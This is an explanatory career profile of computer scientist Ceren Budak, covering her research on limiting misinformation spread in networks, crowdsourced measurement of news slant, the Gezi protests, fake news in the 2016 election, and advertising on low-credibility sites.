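# Ceren Budak's career, from UC Santa Barbara to the University of Michigan

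## Doctoral work at UC Santa Barbara on how information spreads, 2007–2012

Ceren Budak, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan School of Information, studies misinformation, political news and polarization on social media. Budak's field, computational social science, uses large data sets and methods from computer science and statistics to study social questions. Budak did doctoral work at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) from September 2007 to December 2012, then held a postdoctoral post at Microsoft Research in New York. Budak joined Michigan as an assistant professor in November 2015 and became an associate professor in September 2022.

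Budak's CV lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Bilkent University in Turkey, begun in 2003 and finished in June 2007. That September, Budak started a doctorate at UCSB under Amr El Abbadi and Divyakant Agrawal, two computer scientists who specialize in data management. Budak also did summer internships at Microsoft during these years. Most of Budak's papers from the period have both advisers as co-authors. An early exception is a 2010 article with Aydin Buluç and John Gilbert on using graphics processors to compute shortest paths, which soon came up again in Budak's work on rumors.

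Budak's dissertation, *Big Data Challenges and Opportunities* (2012), is about information diffusion, the spread of news, ideas or behavior from person to person through a network. Budak argued that researchers who came to social networks from databases, machine learning or theory tended to apply their home field's techniques directly, and that one viewpoint was too narrow for problems that crossed disciplines. The dissertation therefore borrows from a different field for each task. It uses large data sets to find influential people, and statistics and social science theory to model how users behave. It uses discrete optimization, the mathematics of choosing the best option from a finite but huge set, to limit misinformation, and methods for processing data as it arrives to detect trends. The networks studied were Twitter, Facebook, blogs and Digg, a site where users voted on news links.

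The three also taught the subject to other computer scientists in two conference tutorials in 2011. Budak presented one of them alone, and the other was at the database conference VLDB. In their own tutorial, *Information and Influence Spread in Social Networks*, Castillo, Chen and Lakshmanan (2012) referred readers to the VLDB tutorial for more on diffusion and influential users.

### A correction in a race with a rumor

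The optimization part of this work appeared at the World Wide Web Conference in Hyderabad, where Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2011), in *Limiting the spread of misinformation in social networks*, asked whom to reach first with a correction so that the fewest people end up believing a false message. The problem goes by the name of influence limitation. A technical report that Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi wrote in 2010 under the same title gives more of the motivation. During the shootings at Fort Hood, Texas, a soldier on the base posted incorrect reports of several shooters on Twitter, and television broadcasts repeated them. False claims about swine flu had also spread widely on Twitter and, in the authors' account, caused panic. (Budak's later writing on the harms of misinformation is more guarded.)

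They started with the independent cascade model, in which a few people begin with a message and it spreads in steps. Each newly reached person has one chance to pass the message to each neighbor, and succeeds with a probability attached to that link. Those who receive it make their own attempts in the next step, and the process ends when a step reaches nobody new. The probability can differ by direction, so a person may sway a friend who has little influence in return. Other researchers had used the model for influence maximization, the problem of choosing whom to recruit first so that a message spreads as far as possible.

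Budak and colleagues modeled two messages spreading through the network. The false message, or "bad" campaign, starts with one person. After a delay, someone notices it, and the correction, or "good" campaign, starts with a limited number of people the planner has convinced, called seeds. Each link has one probability of passing on the false message and another of passing on the correction. People adopt whichever message reaches them first and never switch. If both arrive in the same step, they adopt the correction.

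Earlier models of competing campaigns dealt with rival products. Both campaigns started at the same time, spread with the same probabilities and aimed for the largest audience. Models of vaccination had a more similar aim, but in them a vaccinated person protects nobody else, whereas in Budak's work a corrected person goes on to correct others.

Budak and her coauthors then made a strong simplifying assumption, which they named the high-effectiveness property, that everyone who hears the correction accepts it and passes it to every neighbor. Chance then affects only the false message, and flipping a weighted coin for each link determines in advance which links would carry it. The correction saves a person if the length of the shortest path from the nearest seed, plus the delay, is no longer than the false message's shortest path to that person along those links.

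An example with four people shows how the rule works. Ana starts a rumor. She is friends with Ben and Carol, who are both friends with Dan, but Dan does not know Ana. Suppose the rumor passes along every link and the correction starts one step late. The table shows the step in which each message would arrive.

| Person | Rumor from Ana | Correction if Ben is the seed | Correction if Dan is the seed |
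|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 1 (saved) | 2 (lost) |
| Carol | 1 | 3 (lost) | 2 (lost) |
| Dan | 2 | 2 (saved) | 1 (saved) |

Convincing Ben saves two people, both because the correction wins ties, while convincing Dan saves only Dan. If the correction starts two steps late, Ben and Carol already believe the rumor, and only Dan can still be saved.

Simpson, Srinivasan and Thomo (2018) found and repaired a gap in this rule in *Reverse Prevention Sampling for Misinformation Mitigation in Social Networks*. A short enough path is necessary but not sufficient, because the correction must reach everyone along the path in time, not just the last person. In a larger network, for example, the correction might have to go through Ben to reach Eve. Ben hears the rumor first but fails to pass it to Eve, who hears it only later, by a long detour. Going by path lengths alone, the correction reaches Eve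 in time, but Ben already believes the rumor and never passes the correction on. Simpson and colleagues noted that the 2011 paper also contained a correct step-by-step definition of who escapes the rumor, and that the mistake came in translating it into path lengths. The 2011 paper's main guarantee still holds after their repair.

### What a greedy method can promise

Even when corrections always succeed, finding the best seeds is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Budak and colleagues proved this hardness by translating an older problem, set cover, into a problem of choosing seeds. Set cover starts with a collection of overlapping groups and asks whether some fixed number of them, say five, together include everyone. The researchers represented each group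 and each person as a node, linked every group to its members, and added a source whose false message is certain to reach every person in one step. Placing seeds at five group nodes then saves all the people exactly when those five groups include everyone. A fast method for choosing the best seeds would therefore also solve set cover quickly, which no known method does in every case.

What rescues the planner is diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. In the four-person network, with a delay of one step, convincing Carol saves Carol and Dan. If the planner has already convinced Ben, though, convincing Carol adds only Carol, because Ben's correction reaches Dan anyway. In general, write f(A) for the expected number of people whom a set of seeds A saves. The function f is submodular if, whenever a set A is part of a larger set B, adding a new seed v helps A at least as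 much as it helps B:

f(A ∪ {v}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {v}) − f(B)

The property holds for any one outcome of the coin flips because each seed saves a definite group of people, and these groups can overlap. Several seeds together save everyone who is in at least one of their groups, counting each person once. The more seeds there are, the more of a new seed's group is already safe. Averaging over all the outcomes preserves the property.

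Because of diminishing returns, the greedy method is guaranteed to save at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the number of people that the best k seeds would save, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The method picks the seed that saves the most people, then keeps adding the seed that saves the most additional people until it has k seeds. Suppose the best k seeds would save 100 people. At any point in the greedy run, adding all k of them would close the gap between the current tally and 100. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy pick does at least as well as that one. So each round leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k rounds leave at most (1 − 1/k)^k of it, which is never above 1/e, or about 37 percent. In practice this worst-case guarantee is slightly lower, because the planner has to estimate the expected numbers by simulation.

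The guarantee no longer holds if people can reject a correction or keep it to themselves. Suppose Ben and Carol would each accept the correction but never pass it on. Convincing only one of them saves only that person, because Dan still hears the rumor from the other. Convincing both also saves Dan, so the second seed adds two people while the first added one. A greedy method picks seeds one at a time, so it can miss a pair that saves more people together than the two seeds would separately.

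A second version of the model avoids this problem by giving both messages the same probability of passing along each link. If the rumor could pass from Carol to Dan, so could a correction that reached Carol first, and returns diminish again. Budak and colleagues thought this version fit misinformation less well, since people should be more willing to share true information than false. They thought it suited two news articles about the same event, where people forward whichever arrives first.

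### Simulated rumors on real friendships

To see how the method performed outside its worst case, Budak and colleagues simulated campaigns with invented rumors on real friendships from Facebook's regional networks, which grouped users by where they lived. The greedy method is slow because it has to simulate both campaigns many times for each candidate seed, so they compared it with faster rules of thumb such as degree centrality, which here means convincing the people with the most friends. In most cases, these rules did about as well.

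How much a late start hurts the correction depends on the version of the model. If everyone accepts corrections, the correction travels along every friendship while the rumor travels along only some, so the correction tends to have shorter paths and can overcome its late start. It has no such advantage if both messages spread equally well.

In either version, a longer delay can only reduce the number of people protected from the rumor. Since rules that need little computation choose seeds about as well as the greedy method, a platform would probably gain more from noticing a rumor early than from computing the ideal set of seeds.

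A planner also needs to know who has already adopted the rumor, but in practice would know this for only part of the network. The 2010 report does not address this problem, but the published paper adds an algorithm that predicts the missing states from the known ones.

All these results describe the model, and the authors said that its fit to real networks was untested. Its most doubtful part is the assumption that everyone accepts the correction. Simpson and colleagues defend this assumption with two cases: a celebrity, falsely reported dead, who posts a denial from a personal account, and a trusted news organization that films the scene of a reported disaster that never happened. In both, a credible source can offer evidence that settles the matter. Political rumors and health scares are seldom settled this way, so the assumption is much harder to defend for them.

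Later researchers mostly kept the assumption and worked on speed. Simpson and colleagues designed an algorithm that starts from a randomly chosen person instead of simulating what each possible seed would achieve. It simulates the spread of the false message and, if the message reaches that person, searches backward through the network to list everyone from whom a correction would have arrived in time without the rumor cutting it off. After repeating this many times, it chooses the seeds that together appear on the most lists. The guarantee stays at 63 percent, less a small error, while the running time drops by several orders of magnitude, and the method can handle networks with more than 50 million links.

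A draw is wasted, however, if the false message never reaches the person drawn. Working on a similar problem, Tong and Du (2019), in *Beyond Uniform Reverse Sampling*, gave more weight to people whom misinformation was likely to reach. Researchers have also applied models of this type to marketing, where the study of competing campaigns began. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Maximization via Vertex Countering*, used a multi-campaign cascade to work out which of its competitors' promoters a company should win over. Since neither of two competing products is the true one, they dropped the priority for the "good" message and broke ties at random.

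### Whether diffusion is all local

In all of these models, a message travels only along links between people, and a person's behavior depends on what their neighbors do. Researchers call such models local. In the last year of the doctorate, Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2012) questioned that premise in *Diffusion of Information in Social Networks: Is It All Local?*, a paper at the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining. The alternative is that people also respond to the population at large, picking up what is popular whether or not a friend has mentioned it. The three made their answer clear in the title of a workshop paper from the same year, "The Fallacy of Pigeonholing Global Users into Local Models," which is listed in Budak's CV.

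Other groups found similar evidence. Doerr, Tang and colleagues followed Digg for several years and concluded that friends mattered less to the spread of its stories than researchers had thought. *Information Diffusion and External Influence in Networks*, a study of links posted on Twitter over one month, attributed only about 71 percent of the information volume to diffusion through the network. The rest seemed to jump across the network, which the study's model could explain only by outside influence.

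In the 2011 paper, a rumor starts from one person and can reach others only through friends. This does not fit the false reports from Fort Hood well, because they were also broadcast on television, where viewers could have heard them before any correction reached them through friends.

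## Microsoft Research and the turn to social science, 2011–2015

Budak's doctoral work mostly modeled how people might influence one another. At Microsoft Research, Budak shifted toward measuring what people actually read and shared. An older CV of Budak's lists internships there in Mountain View, California, from May to August in both 2011 and 2012, and a postdoctoral post at the New York lab from July 2013 to July 2015.

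Microsoft researcher Rakesh Agrawal (not Budak's doctoral adviser, Divyakant Agrawal) supervised both internships. Anitha Kannan co-supervised the first, which dealt with inferring people's interests from their social networks and led to a 2014 working paper. The second led to a 2013 World Wide Web Conference paper on Twitter chats, in which people interested in a topic meet at a set hour and mark their posts with a shared hashtag.

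In *On Participation in Group Chats on Twitter*, Budak and Agrawal (2013) studied what predicts whether a newcomer to a Twitter group chat will return. Using two years of posts from 30 education chats, they compared five factors: the newcomer's own activity, the character of the group, whether others responded to the newcomer, how similar the newcomer's language was to the group's, and geographic distance. Similarity of language, measured on more than 80 features such as sentence length and punctuation, was the best predictor, and distance was the worst. Before adjusting for the other factors, newcomers who were mentioned by someone during their first session had about 2.7 times the odds of returning of those who were not.

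Together, these factors explained only a little of who returned. A model with every factor except distance scored 0.14 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. It is also unclear from the data whether people came back because they fitted in, or whether those who already had much in common with the group both wrote like it and came back. Budak soon faced the same difficulty in a study of protesters.

The New York lab moved into its permanent space in August 2013, a month after Budak arrived. Microsoft Research's *MSR NYC Lab Opening* lists the sociologist Duncan Watts and the economist Justin Rao among the speakers, and both became Budak's co-authors. She also wrote papers with Sharad Goel, who was at Stanford by the time they came out, and Giorgos Zervas of Boston University. Budak organized the lab's data science seminar series in 2014 and 2015, and taught at Microsoft's Data Science Summer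 School in 2015. Math for America's *Jake Hofman*, a profile of the school's director, describes the school as a program to promote diversity in computer science.

### Measuring the slant of the news

Researchers had long been able to rank American news outlets from liberal to conservative, but they disagreed about how far apart the outlets were. Some inferred an outlet's politics from those of its audience. This method gives an order but not distances, since even a slight difference between two outlets could divide their readers along party lines. Others looked in the text for citations of policy groups or for partisan phrases, but most political articles contain neither. Tim Groseclose and Jeffrey Milyo compared the policy groups that outlets cited with those that members of Congress cited, and concluded in 2005 that the media had a strong liberal bias. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro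 counted partisan phrases such as "death tax."

In *Fair and Balanced?* (2016), Budak, Goel and Rao measured media bias through crowdsourced content analysis. They paid many online workers to read and label news articles, then combined the labels into a measurement. Earlier studies of media bias had relied on undergraduates to do the labeling, which limited how much they could cover.

The articles came from the browsing records of people in the United States who had installed the Bing Toolbar, an add-on for Internet Explorer. The researchers chose 13 major news outlets and two political blogs, Daily Kos on the left and Breitbart on the right. They collected the 803,146 articles from these sites that at least ten toolbar users had opened in 2013.

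Many of the articles were about sports, weather or celebrities. To find the political ones, the researchers first paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label 10,005 articles as news or not. They used these labels to train a statistical model that classified an article by how often 1,000 common words appeared in its title and first 100 words. The model classified 340,191 articles as news. A second model, trained the same way on another 10,005 labels, identified 114,814 articles about US politics, 14 percent of the original collection.

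In a test on 1,005 news articles, each labeled by two workers, the filter's politics model was right 87 percent of the time when the workers agreed and 78 percent of the time overall. The workers disagreed on almost a quarter of the articles, so part of the error came from articles that are hard to classify, such as a story about the president's vacation plans.

Paying a crowd to read all 114,814 articles would have cost too much, so the researchers drew two political articles from each outlet, where available, for each day of 2013. An article's chance of selection was proportional to its readership. The resulting 10,502 articles therefore reflect what an outlet's readers saw more than what it published, but the results barely changed when the researchers weighted all articles equally or used only those on the home page.

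The 749 workers who judged these articles had to pass a test of political knowledge, and none could rate more than 100 articles. They assigned each article a topic and marked it as news or opinion. They then rated, on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative, how it generally portrayed members of the Democratic Party and, separately, members of the Republican Party.

The researchers scored each answer from −1 to 1, with positive scores for answers that favored the Republican side. An article's slant is the average of its two scores. If an article is somewhat negative toward Democrats (0.5) and neutral toward Republicans (0), its slant is 0.25. An article that is very negative toward both parties gets 0, as does one that is neutral toward both. An outlet's slant is the average slant of its articles.

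Two workers rated each article, but only one of them saw the name of the outlet. The name made little difference, and the main results use only the rating from the worker who did not see it. One person's judgment is weak evidence of a single article's slant, but with about 700 articles per outlet, individual errors should largely cancel out unless most of them lean the same way. It is also reassuring that the ratings had no correlation with the workers' own party and that the two workers on an article agreed 81 percent of the time.

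The outlets fell in a familiar order, from Daily Kos on the left (−0.24) to Breitbart on the right (0.17). Among the major outlets, the *New York Times* was furthest left at −0.05 and Fox News furthest right at 0.11. Budak and colleagues considered this 0.16 gap remarkably small, because neighboring answers on the five-point scale are 0.5 apart.

The gap looks larger by other measures. Moving one step on one of the two questions changes an article's slant by only 0.25, so the gap is equivalent to nearly two in three Fox articles being a step more favorable to Republicans, or less favorable to Democrats, than those in the *Times*. It is also about two-fifths of the distance between the two openly partisan blogs.

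Outlets look more similar when only news reports are counted. Fox's reports averaged 0.03, compared with 0.28 for its opinion pieces. In the *Times*, 70 percent of reports were neutral, about 20 percent leaned left and 10 percent leaned right. Almost every outlet was negative toward both parties on average. Conservative outlets treated Republicans much as centrist outlets did but were harsher on Democrats, while liberal outlets did the reverse.

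An outlet can also be partisan in what it chooses to cover. Fox and the *Times* gave most topics similar amounts of space, with a correlation of 0.83, but they differed on scandals. Democratic scandals made up almost 10 percent of political articles on Fox and Republican scandals 1.5 percent, while each made up 4 percent in the *Times*. Across all 15 outlets, scandals were the only topics whose share of coverage had a statistically significant relationship with slant, but with so few outlets the test could easily miss weaker relationships. The topics were also broad, so two outlets could devote the same share of articles to the economy and still pick very different stories.

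Budak and colleagues acknowledged three limits of their study. The year they studied, 2013, had no presidential or midterm election, and they did not measure how coverage affected readers. The most serious limit is that they measured slant toward parties, while an article can push a liberal or conservative position without favoring a party. A report that argued for stricter gun laws without mentioning politicians could score 0. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025), which presents a framework for analyzing news at scale, describes another bias that looks like neutrality, in which journalists present plainly unequal views as equally sound. Budak and colleagues similarly wrote that balanced coverage may not inform voters well when the facts favor one party.

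Their results support the claim that news reports in major outlets seldom openly took a party's side in 2013, but they do not rule out a good deal of other kinds of bias.

Budak continued to work with crowd labels after leaving Microsoft. A later CV lists a 2016 paper with Rao that used crowd labels to study the efficiency of charities, and a 2021 article with R. Kelly Garrett and Daniel Sude on making such labels more accurate.

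### What online shops and news sites get from ads

Budak, Goel and colleagues also used browsing records from an Internet Explorer toolbar to study how news sites and other businesses depend on display ads, the graphical ads beside a page's content. Ad blockers and proposed limits on tracking threatened these ads. For *Understanding Emerging Threats to Online Advertising*, presented at the 2016 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation, the researchers followed 13.6 million people for a year and identified 321 million visits to shopping sites. Only 3 percent of the visits began with a click on a display ad, compared with 8 percent for search ads and 29 percent for ordinary search results. Clicks are an imperfect measure, since an ad can work without a click and some people who click would have visited the shop anyway. When the researchers also credited ads that a person had clicked in the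 four weeks before going directly to a shop, the share rose only to 3.4 percent. Publishers had more to lose than shops, because 91 percent of news sites showed display ads. The researchers calculated that a site could replace its display ad income if a quarter of its loyal visitors, those who came at least ten times a month, paid about $2 a month, though they thought that level of support might be optimistic. At Michigan, Budak later studied display ads as a source of income for low-credibility sites.

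### Who joined the Gezi protests

On May 28, 2013, about 50 environmentalists occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul to stop the government from replacing it with a shopping mall. The police used violence to try to disperse them the next day, and protests spread across Turkey and continued through the summer. Observers remarked on the solidarity among groups that had long been indifferent or hostile to one another, and spoke of a "Gezi spirit."

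In *Dissecting the Spirit of Gezi* (2015), Budak and Watts asked where this solidarity came from. Protesting together might have changed people's attitudes (influence), or the protests might have attracted people who already felt warmer toward other groups (selection). Interviews with protesters cannot easily separate the two, because they begin after the event and leave out everyone who stayed away. Researchers would normally use a panel, surveying the same people repeatedly, but they would have had to set it up before protests that nobody expected.

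Because old tweets remain available, Budak and Watts could assemble a panel after the protests. They began with 333,349 Twitter users who had retweeted a member of parliament at least once in the 17 months before the protests. More than half had done so only once, which was too few retweets to infer their politics from, so the researchers kept the 31,518 who had at least ten. They assigned people to a party if at least half of these retweets were of its members, which left 30,323 people. The panel included only people who stayed active on Twitter during the protests and for five months afterward.

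The researchers then counted as participants the 14,274 panel members who had used a Gezi hashtag during the protests. This definition was loose, and it failed for supporters of the governing AKP. A third of them had used a hashtag, but when the researchers read the tweets of 15 of these users, they found that 13 were hostile to the protests. They therefore limited the main analysis to the three opposition parties: the center-left CHP, the far-right Turkish nationalist MHP and the far-left BDP, which is associated with Kurdish nationalism. They also identified 471 participants across all parties who had announced on the app Foursquare that they were at a protest, which showed that they had been there or at least claimed to be.

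Budak and Watts measured solidarity as the probability that, when a person retweeted a politician, the politician belonged to one of the other two opposition parties. They called this probability "affinity" and estimated it with a statistical model that allowed for some people tweeting far more than others.

Selection showed up in all three parties. Before the protests began, future participants from the BDP and the MHP already had about twice the affinity of fellow supporters who would stay out, and those from the CHP about one and a half times. Influence was more uneven. Non-participants did not change significantly in any party, whereas affinity rose sharply among participants from the MHP and the BDP:

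| Participants | People | Affinity before | Affinity during |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHP, hashtag only | 2,108 | 2% | 4% |
| MHP, with a protest check-in | 82 | 6% | 13% |
| BDP, hashtag only | 1,239 | 6% | 12% |
| BDP, with a protest check-in | 34 | 7% | 24% |

In these two parties, affinity fell only slightly in the five months after the protests, which suggests people had done more during the protests than pass on useful news from other parties' politicians. Among CHP participants who used only a hashtag, a small rise disappeared afterward. Those with check-ins showed no significant change.

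Budak and Watts concluded that selection and influence both mattered but that selection dominated. Selection was more widespread, since only it appeared in every opposition party, including the CHP, whose supporters made up 57 percent of the opposition participants in the panel. It is less clear that selection had the larger effect. Among the hashtag-only participants of the MHP and the BDP, the protests doubled an affinity that was already about twice that of non-participants, so influence was about as strong as selection. The largest change, from 7 to 24 percent, is based on only 34 people.

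The comparison with non-participants makes it unlikely that the change merely reflected a countrywide shift toward solidarity. But people chose whether to take part, and those who did may already have been readier to change. Budak and Watts got nearly the same results when they repeated the analysis with a minimum of five retweets instead of ten. Neither version covers people who had shown little interest in politics before the protests, although interview studies had found many of them among the protesters. These people had the least settled party loyalties, and the panel data cannot show whether Gezi changed them.

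## The University of Michigan, from appointment to tenure, 2015–2022

Budak started as an assistant professor at Michigan in November 2015, four months after leaving Microsoft. Budak's CV also lists a secondary, or courtesy, appointment in computer science and engineering from January 2017. Budak taught courses on networks and data analysis. Budak's research moved further toward politics, and much of it drew on the 2016 presidential election.

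### What voters read and remembered in 2016

After the 2016 election, some journalists claimed that fake news on social media had decided it. Budak studied the campaign with a group from Michigan and Georgetown University, including the Georgetown computer scientist Lisa Singh. In their book *Words That Matter* (Bode, Budak and colleagues, 2020), they traced information from the campaigns to journalists and on to the public. They combined journalists' tweets and published stories with telephone interviews by Gallup. Every day from July 11 to November 7, 2016, Gallup asked 500 adults what they had recently read, seen or heard about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

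In *How news and social media shape American voters*, an interview with the co-author Jonathan Ladd, Matt Grossmann summed up the main finding as being that people heard a series of negative things about Trump but remembered one big scandal about Clinton, the investigation into her emails.

Budak (2019) used the same interviews in *What happened?*, where she examined how much of the news that people shared on Twitter about the candidates came from "fake news publishers." These were low-credibility sources, which fact-checkers or researchers have listed as often printing false or misleading stories. Budak took them from a list that the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu had merged from five earlier ones. For traditional outlets, she used the 5,497 sites in the news category of Alexa, a web traffic company, minus any on the fake news list. Classifying publishers avoids having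 to check every story, but it counts true stories from listed sites as fake news and misses false ones from ordinary newspapers.

The tweets came from a service that could draw random samples from all of Twitter. For each day from May 2014 to the end of 2016, Budak had 5,000 tweets containing "Trump" and 5,000 containing "Clinton." Because every day contributed the same number of tweets, a few sensational days could not dominate the results. About 1.7 million of the tweets linked to a publisher on either list.

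Roughly four times as many users shared traditional news as shared fake news. The difference came from the number of articles, since the average article from either kind of publisher had just under three sharers. The proportion of fake news grew during the campaign, from about 20 percent before the party conventions to 30 percent after the nominations and 40 percent right before the election. It was higher in tweets about Clinton than in tweets about Trump.

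The growth also tracked Clinton's lead over Trump in favorability, with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation was highest, at 0.85, when Budak compared Clinton's lead with the fake news share four days later. One would expect the opposite if fake news was driving people away from Clinton. Budak suggested that publishers or readers may have been reacting to Clinton's gains, or that some third factor influenced both. The four-day lag is weak evidence for any of these explanations, because two measures that change slowly over a few months can easily correlate by coincidence.

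Budak then compared what the two kinds of publisher covered, using 15 topics. Clinton's emails made up 31 percent of fake news shares on these topics and 16 percent of traditional news shares. The state of the race made up 24 percent of fake news shares and 48 percent of traditional ones. But emails still took up more of the traditional coverage than the economy or any other policy issue, which Budak regarded as a failure of the traditional press.

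To see which coverage people's memories resembled, Budak scored every word that came up in the Gallup interviews by how typical it was of fake news. The calculation starts from a word's odds, its count divided by the count of all other words, and compares the odds in the two sets of articles:

z = (log odds in fake news − log odds in traditional news) / standard error

Budak added the combined word counts of both sets to each set before calculating the odds, which keeps rare words from getting extreme scores by chance. A positive score means the word is more typical of fake news. "Email" scored 68.2 for Clinton and "debate" scored −48.5.

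The words people used most often about Clinton resembled those in fake news, especially among Republicans, while Democrats' words were closer to traditional coverage. The two parties hardly differed in the words they used about Trump. Younger people and men also used words more typical of fake news, but race and region made no significant difference.

These results do not show that anyone got their information from fake news. Dividing by the standard error lets a very common word score high even if its frequency differs only modestly between the two sets. "Email" was common in both, and Budak pointed out that someone who mentioned it could well have heard about it from a traditional outlet.

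### One set of tweets, five lists

Budak's figures look high next to those in *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), which matched Twitter accounts to voters. In that study, fake news made up nearly 6 percent of news consumption, and 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of the exposure to it. But Grinberg and colleagues measured what voters were exposed to, while Budak measured what accounts of any kind posted about two candidates.

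The choice of list alone can produce a gap this large. In *Higher Ground?*, Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) counted the fake news in one collection of tweets using five different lists. They presented the work at the International AAAI Conference on Web and Social Media (ICWSM), a leading venue in computational social science. Lia Bozarth was one of Budak's doctoral students.

| List | Sites | Who compiled it |
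|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 1,183 | The staff of a small independent outlet |
| Zimdars | 786 | Scholars and librarians |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu | 673 | Economists, from five earlier lists |
| PolitiFact | 327 | Fact-checkers working with Facebook |
| Daily Dot | 175 | A news site, largely from earlier lists |

Nearly half of the 1,884 sites appeared on only one list, and 5.7 percent appeared on all five. The compilers agreed most about sites that fabricate stories and less about clickbait, junk science, hate and heavily biased sites.

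Bozarth and colleagues paired each fake news list with each of three lists of traditional outlets, which gave 15 combinations. For each one they calculated

prevalence = F / (F + T)

where F is the number of tweets linking to fake news sites and T the number linking to traditional ones. Depending on the combination, the result was anywhere from less than 3 percent to more than 40 percent. The main reason was sites of "mixed" factualness, which publish both reliable and unreliable stories and have large audiences. When the researchers left these sites out, the range fell to between 1.3 and 20.1 percent. The choice of traditional list hardly mattered.

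The level of fake news reported in Budak's 2019 paper therefore depends heavily on the list used. The trend is much more reliable, since all 15 combinations showed fake news rising during the general election campaign, typically by about 0.07 percentage points a day, or roughly 10 points between mid-June and mid-November. Whichever lists the researchers used, fake news sites also devoted a larger share of their coverage to Clinton's emails than traditional outlets did, and a smaller share to the state of the race.

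The fake news share generally dipped around debates and other scheduled events, perhaps just because traditional outlets covered these heavily. After scandals, it rose under some lists of fake news publishers and fell under others.

The agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than 15 separate confirmations would be, because some of the combinations share many sites. The economists' list contains all of PolitiFact's, and the Daily Dot drew on existing lists. Bozarth and colleagues advised researchers to repeat their analyses with two quite different lists, such as those of Media Bias/Fact Check and PolitiFact, and to treat the results as a range.

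### Who sells the ads on fake news sites

In the 2011 model, Budak had tried to limit misinformation by choosing whom to reach with a correction. A decade later, Budak and Bozarth looked at publishers' income. They borrowed a framework from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that law, social norms, markets and architecture (the design of the software) all regulate behavior online. In *Market Forces* (Bozarth and Budak, 2021), they examined markets by asking what would happen if large advertising firms refused to serve fake news sites.

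The firms run ad servers, systems that fill the advertising space on a web page. When someone opens the page, an ad server offers each space for sale, advertisers bid automatically, and the winner's ad appears. Advertisers can exclude broad categories such as pornography but have little control over which sites their ads appear on. The firms can stop supplying ads to a site altogether.

Between September and December 2019, Bozarth and Budak had a program visit the home pages of about 1,600 news sites and scroll down them as a person would. It recorded 1.32 million ads from 565 ad servers. They took the problem sites from the Zimdars list. They called a site "fake" if the list tagged it as fabricating or grossly distorting news, and used "low-quality" for the list's problem sites more broadly. They called an ad server "credible" if neither public lists of malicious domains nor a security scan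 flagged it as risky, so the term refers to computer security, not a firm's standards for news.

Fake news sites used ten more ad servers on average than traditional sites of the same age and popularity. A larger share of fake news sites had no ads at all, 30 percent compared with 23 percent of traditional sites, but many of those ad-free fake news sites were tiny and had little traffic to sell to advertisers.

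Weighted by site traffic, 61 percent of the ads on fake news sites came from the ten largest credible ad servers according to the paper's results, or 67 percent according to its abstract. Google alone delivered 48 percent of the ads on fake news sites and 32 percent on low-quality ones. Bozarth and Budak followed their earlier advice and repeated the analysis with PolitiFact's list, and Google's share on fake news sites was then 62 percent.

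They also estimated that a boycott would cost the top ten firms a combined $24,500 to $28,600 a month from fake news sites and $985,700 to $1.15 million from low-quality sites. (The abstract gives the larger range for "fake news sites.") To get these figures, they multiplied each firm's share of the ads by the number of visits to the sites and by the usual price of showing an ad a thousand times, $2.40 to $2.80. The formula allows for only one ad per visit, so the real sums may well have been several times higher. Even so, they would be trivial for Google, whose estimated share was at most about $650,000 a month.

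A boycott's effect on the publishers is harder to predict. About 7 percent of the fake news sites got all their ads from the top ten servers, and about half got more than a third of their ads from them. Bozarth and Budak reasoned that even very profitable industries have margins below 20 percent, so a site that lost a third of its ads would lose money. This assumes that the site could not replace those ads, although the data included hundreds of other ad servers. A blocked publisher could also move to a new web address, and one with political aims might carry on at a loss. Bozarth and Budak discussed most of these problems and made no policy recommendation, because they could not settle whether advertising firms should regulate speech.

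Google responded to the findings in Marketing Brew's *Nearly half of all ads on fake news sites come from Google* (2021) by saying it had removed ads from more than 1.3 billion pages. That number is hard to compare with the study's, which counted ads on particular sites. In a companion article, Bozarth and Budak (2021) studied the online retailers that advertised on low-credibility news sites.

### Discussions, crowds and language

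Much of Budak's other work at Michigan came out of long collaborations. She worked with Paul Resnick, also at the School of Information, and R. Kelly Garrett of Ohio State University to study how people discuss the news online. In a 2017 paper with Julia Kamin, they reported that comment sections keep more users when replies appear beneath the comments they answer. The National Science Foundation gave Budak, Resnick and Garrett about $500,000 to measure and improve the quality of online news discussions.

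Resnick, Budak and the doctoral student Ashwin Rajadesingan also studied political conversations on Reddit, which is divided into forums called subreddits. They found that people often talk politics in subreddits about other subjects, and that these conversations are less toxic than those in political subreddits. The three researchers and several others later designed an online game that corrects players' mistaken beliefs about what supporters of the other party think. According to the abstract in the NSF's public repository, playing it made Democrats feel less negative about Republicans, but Republicans' feelings about Democrats did not improve significantly.

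In a 2025 article with Bozarth and others, Garrett and Budak also studied the timing of news. They analyzed several million articles published over 28 months and found that high- and low-credibility publishers tended to produce more news at the same times. But their sudden bursts of coverage usually came at different times and were about different subjects, so a reader who relied on low-credibility publishers would have seen different big stories.

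Budak worked with two more Michigan colleagues, Daniel Romero and Lionel Robert, on online crowds, the large groups of volunteers who write Wikipedia or build free software. With another NSF grant of about $500,000, they studied how such groups cope with shocks, including the censorship of Chinese Wikipedia and sudden surges of attention to projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

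Budak and David Jurgens studied language. With the doctoral student Julia Mendelsohn, they built computer models of how people frame immigration on social media, meaning which aspects of it they emphasize. In a 2023 paper on European Twitter users, the three and Sayan Ghosh studied how information spreads, which was also the subject of Budak's dissertation. People who knew only one language had 16 times the odds of sharing a website from another language if they had a multilingual contact, and four times the odds of sharing a hashtag. Multilingual people mattered most for spreading information that others in their country could not easily get, such as news from distant places.

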